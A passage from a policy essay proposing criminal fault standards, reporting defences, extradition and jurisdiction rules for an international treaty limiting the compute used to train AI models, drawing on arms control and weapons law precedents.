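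The main constitutional concern is imprisoning someone who did not know she was breaking the limit. Canada's Supreme Court has accepted imprisonment for a marked departure from reasonable care, and German law already allows imprisonment for gross negligence. The clause also lets a court impose a lighter sentence, because it requires only that the maximum sentence be at least a certain length.

### Small overshoots and prompt reports

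The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither side could predict the size of an explosion exactly. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the understanding.

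Some American officials disliked the idea. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé (1976) called an earlier oral version "too loose" and warned that it could make compliance hard to monitor. He wanted much tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them.

An AI agreement could be stricter, because a developer can count operations during a run and end it before the limit, whereas a nuclear test cannot be stopped halfway. An allowance of perhaps 5% would probably be enough, and it should apply only if the developer had submitted an honest estimate below the limit. Otherwise companies would plan runs of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. The run in the example exceeded the limit by 30%, so it would not qualify.

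Larger accidents need a different rule. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it, but the state may never learn of the run unless the developer reports it. National laws already offer some ways to encourage such reporting. Under Germany's *War Weapons Control Act*, a person who brings conventional war weapons into the country without the required licence is not punished if she voluntarily hands them over without delay. The U.S. Code exempts an otherwise blameless person who tries to destroy or seize a chemical weapon in an emergency.

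An AI version might read:

> A person who did not intend the run to exceed the limit commits no offence if, on first suspecting that it has exceeded or will exceed the limit, she stops it and informs the authority without delay.

The rule would excuse a developer who discovered the mistake on day 50 and stopped, but not one who continued for the last ten days to avoid wasting the money. It would also excuse some people who had been grossly negligent, which would weaken the incentive to check beforehand. That is probably worth accepting, because the authority can inspect a model only if it knows about it.

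The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* prohibits retaliation, including criminal charges, against people who report violations in good faith. The fault clause should refer to that protection, so that an engineer who helped with a prohibited training run can report it safely even if her employer wants to conceal it.

### Defining the fault terms

An undefined word such as "intentionally" would leave the developer who suspected at the mercy of each country's case law. The agreement could instead adopt the test that the EU's highest court used in *Afrasiabi*:

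> A person acts intentionally if she means the run to exceed the limit, knows that it will, or is aware that it may and accepts that possibility.

Common-law governments may find the last part unfamiliar, but they could use recklessness in their statutes as long as it covered everyone the definition covers.

The agreement also has to define what a developer must know to be liable. A developer who knows the size of her model and that it will process 7.2 trillion tokens should not be able to avoid liability by never multiplying the two figures. A good definition would therefore require her to know both figures, but not to have calculated their product.

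Some mistakes concern the counting rule. Scher and colleagues count the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit arithmetic would presumably count double and exceed the limit. A developer might know every technical fact about her run and still misunderstand this rule. Like the Harvard Sussex draft, the agreement could excuse her if her mistake was reasonable, for example because the authority had confirmed her calculation.

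### A default rule for silent statutes

> If a Party's statute names no mental state for an offence under this Agreement, its courts shall require at least gross negligence before they impose a prison sentence.

This rule would stop a state from creating strict liability by accidentally leaving out a fault word. It should only add a fault requirement. If a statute already requires intent, the treaty should not allow a court to convict for carelessness, because the accused was entitled to rely on the statute.

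Courts in some countries can apply a treaty directly, but UK courts generally cannot, so Parliament would have to enact the default rule. A government passing such a law could instead specify the mental state in the offence itself, so the default rule is the least useful of the supporting provisions.

### Dual criminality based on conduct

> Dual criminality is satisfied if the conduct described in the request would be an offence under the laws of both Parties, whatever each Party calls it. A Party shall not refuse extradition solely because the requesting Party's offence requires less serious fault than its own.

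The first sentence follows the UN Convention against Corruption. The second goes further, and it matters most if the agreement requires states only to punish intentional violations. A state that punishes nothing beyond those would then have to extradite the developer even if nobody noticed the mistake. Many governments would reject that, because she would have committed no crime under their law.

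If all parties adopt a common offence of gross negligence, the second sentence would affect only people accused of ordinary carelessness, so negotiators would lose little by dropping it. They should keep the first sentence, because states will draft their AI offences differently even when they agree on the level of fault required.

### Jurisdiction over people and companies

The US chemical weapons law applies to conduct in the US, conduct by Americans abroad, acts against Americans abroad, and acts against US government property anywhere. The last two grounds require a victim or a target, so they would rarely apply to a training run. An AI agreement should cover conduct in a state's territory and conduct by its nationals and residents anywhere. It should also cover anyone who directs a run from that territory, since the chips may be in another country.

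Drafters also have to check that a borrowed offence applies abroad. The *War Weapons Control Act* has a rule that covers Germans abroad, but the rule does not extend to the offence of producing conventional war weapons without a licence. A state that based its AI law on that offence might be unable to punish a national who trained a model in a country where doing so was legal.

UK law offers a useful model for corporate liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how Britain has extended corporate criminal liability abroad through duties to prevent bribery, fraud, tax evasion and other offences, and expects the same approach to reach AI. The paper covers crimes that AI agents help to commit, but a similar duty would suit training runs. A company would be liable if its staff exceeded the limit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors would not have to find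 one manager who knew everything, which was the difficulty in the Castle case.

Germany cannot convict companies of crimes, so the agreement should accept a large administrative fine instead. It should also apply the limit to the whole run, even when several sites share the work.

### Reporting the standard each state chose

The weapons treaties' official tables leave out fault standards. An AI agreement could avoid this omission by requiring each member to complete a short form stating its fault standard within, say, 180 days of joining. The entries below show how a state that had adopted the gross negligence clause might complete the form.

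| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| What mental state must accompany starting the run? | Intent |
| What must the offender have known about its size? | That it might exceed the limit, or gross negligence |
| What if she wrongly believed she had authorisation? | A reasonable mistake is a defence |
| Who must prove each point? | The prosecutor; the accused need only raise the defence |
| What is the maximum sentence? | Five years for intent; two for gross negligence |
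| Does the offence apply abroad? | Yes, to nationals, residents and companies |

Each answer should cite the statute and include a translation of the relevant words and their legal definitions. States should also report amendments and the first judgments that interpret the offence. Governments would have to answer these questions anyway to draft the law, though they might object to the paperwork.

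### What to keep if states cannot agree on everything

The most important provision is the one that requires each country to create an offence covering at least intentional conduct, with a maximum sentence high enough for extradition. The proliferation cases support putting this first, because traffickers mostly used countries that had no suitable offence. The order of the other provisions is a matter of judgement, because there is little direct evidence on it.

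The definition of intent should probably come second, since it determines whether a developer who suspected a breach and carried on is liable. The reporting duty should come third, because it would take little effort and show whether states had kept their promises. The first sentence on dual criminality and the jurisdiction rules come next. The gross negligence offence would be valuable, but if it threatened to prevent an agreement, states could deal with careless overshoots through fines and orders to stop.

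Once the agreement is in force, a few signs would suggest that the fault clause is failing. Each also has a less worrying explanation.

| Sign | Possible problem | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors repeatedly drop cases because no single person knew the total | The standard is too demanding, or the company offence is missing | The developers had taken reasonable care |
| States refuse extradition because the mental elements differ | The floor is too low for the cases that arise | The requests left out important facts |
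| Companies move the people who approve runs to states that punish only intent | They are choosing a lenient standard | Tax, pay or the location of skilled staff |
| No developer ever reports an overshoot | Developers do not trust the reporting defence | There were no overshoots |
| Companies abandon runs far below the limit | They fear prosecution for honest mistakes | The runs were too expensive |

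Inspectors could get better evidence by comparing each developer's estimate with the measured total. Honest developers will sometimes underestimate because they forget a pass over the data, but the size of the planned run should have little effect on how often this happens. If developers planning runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP underestimate much more often than those planning 3 × 10^23, some of them are probably using miscounts as an excuse to exceed the limit.
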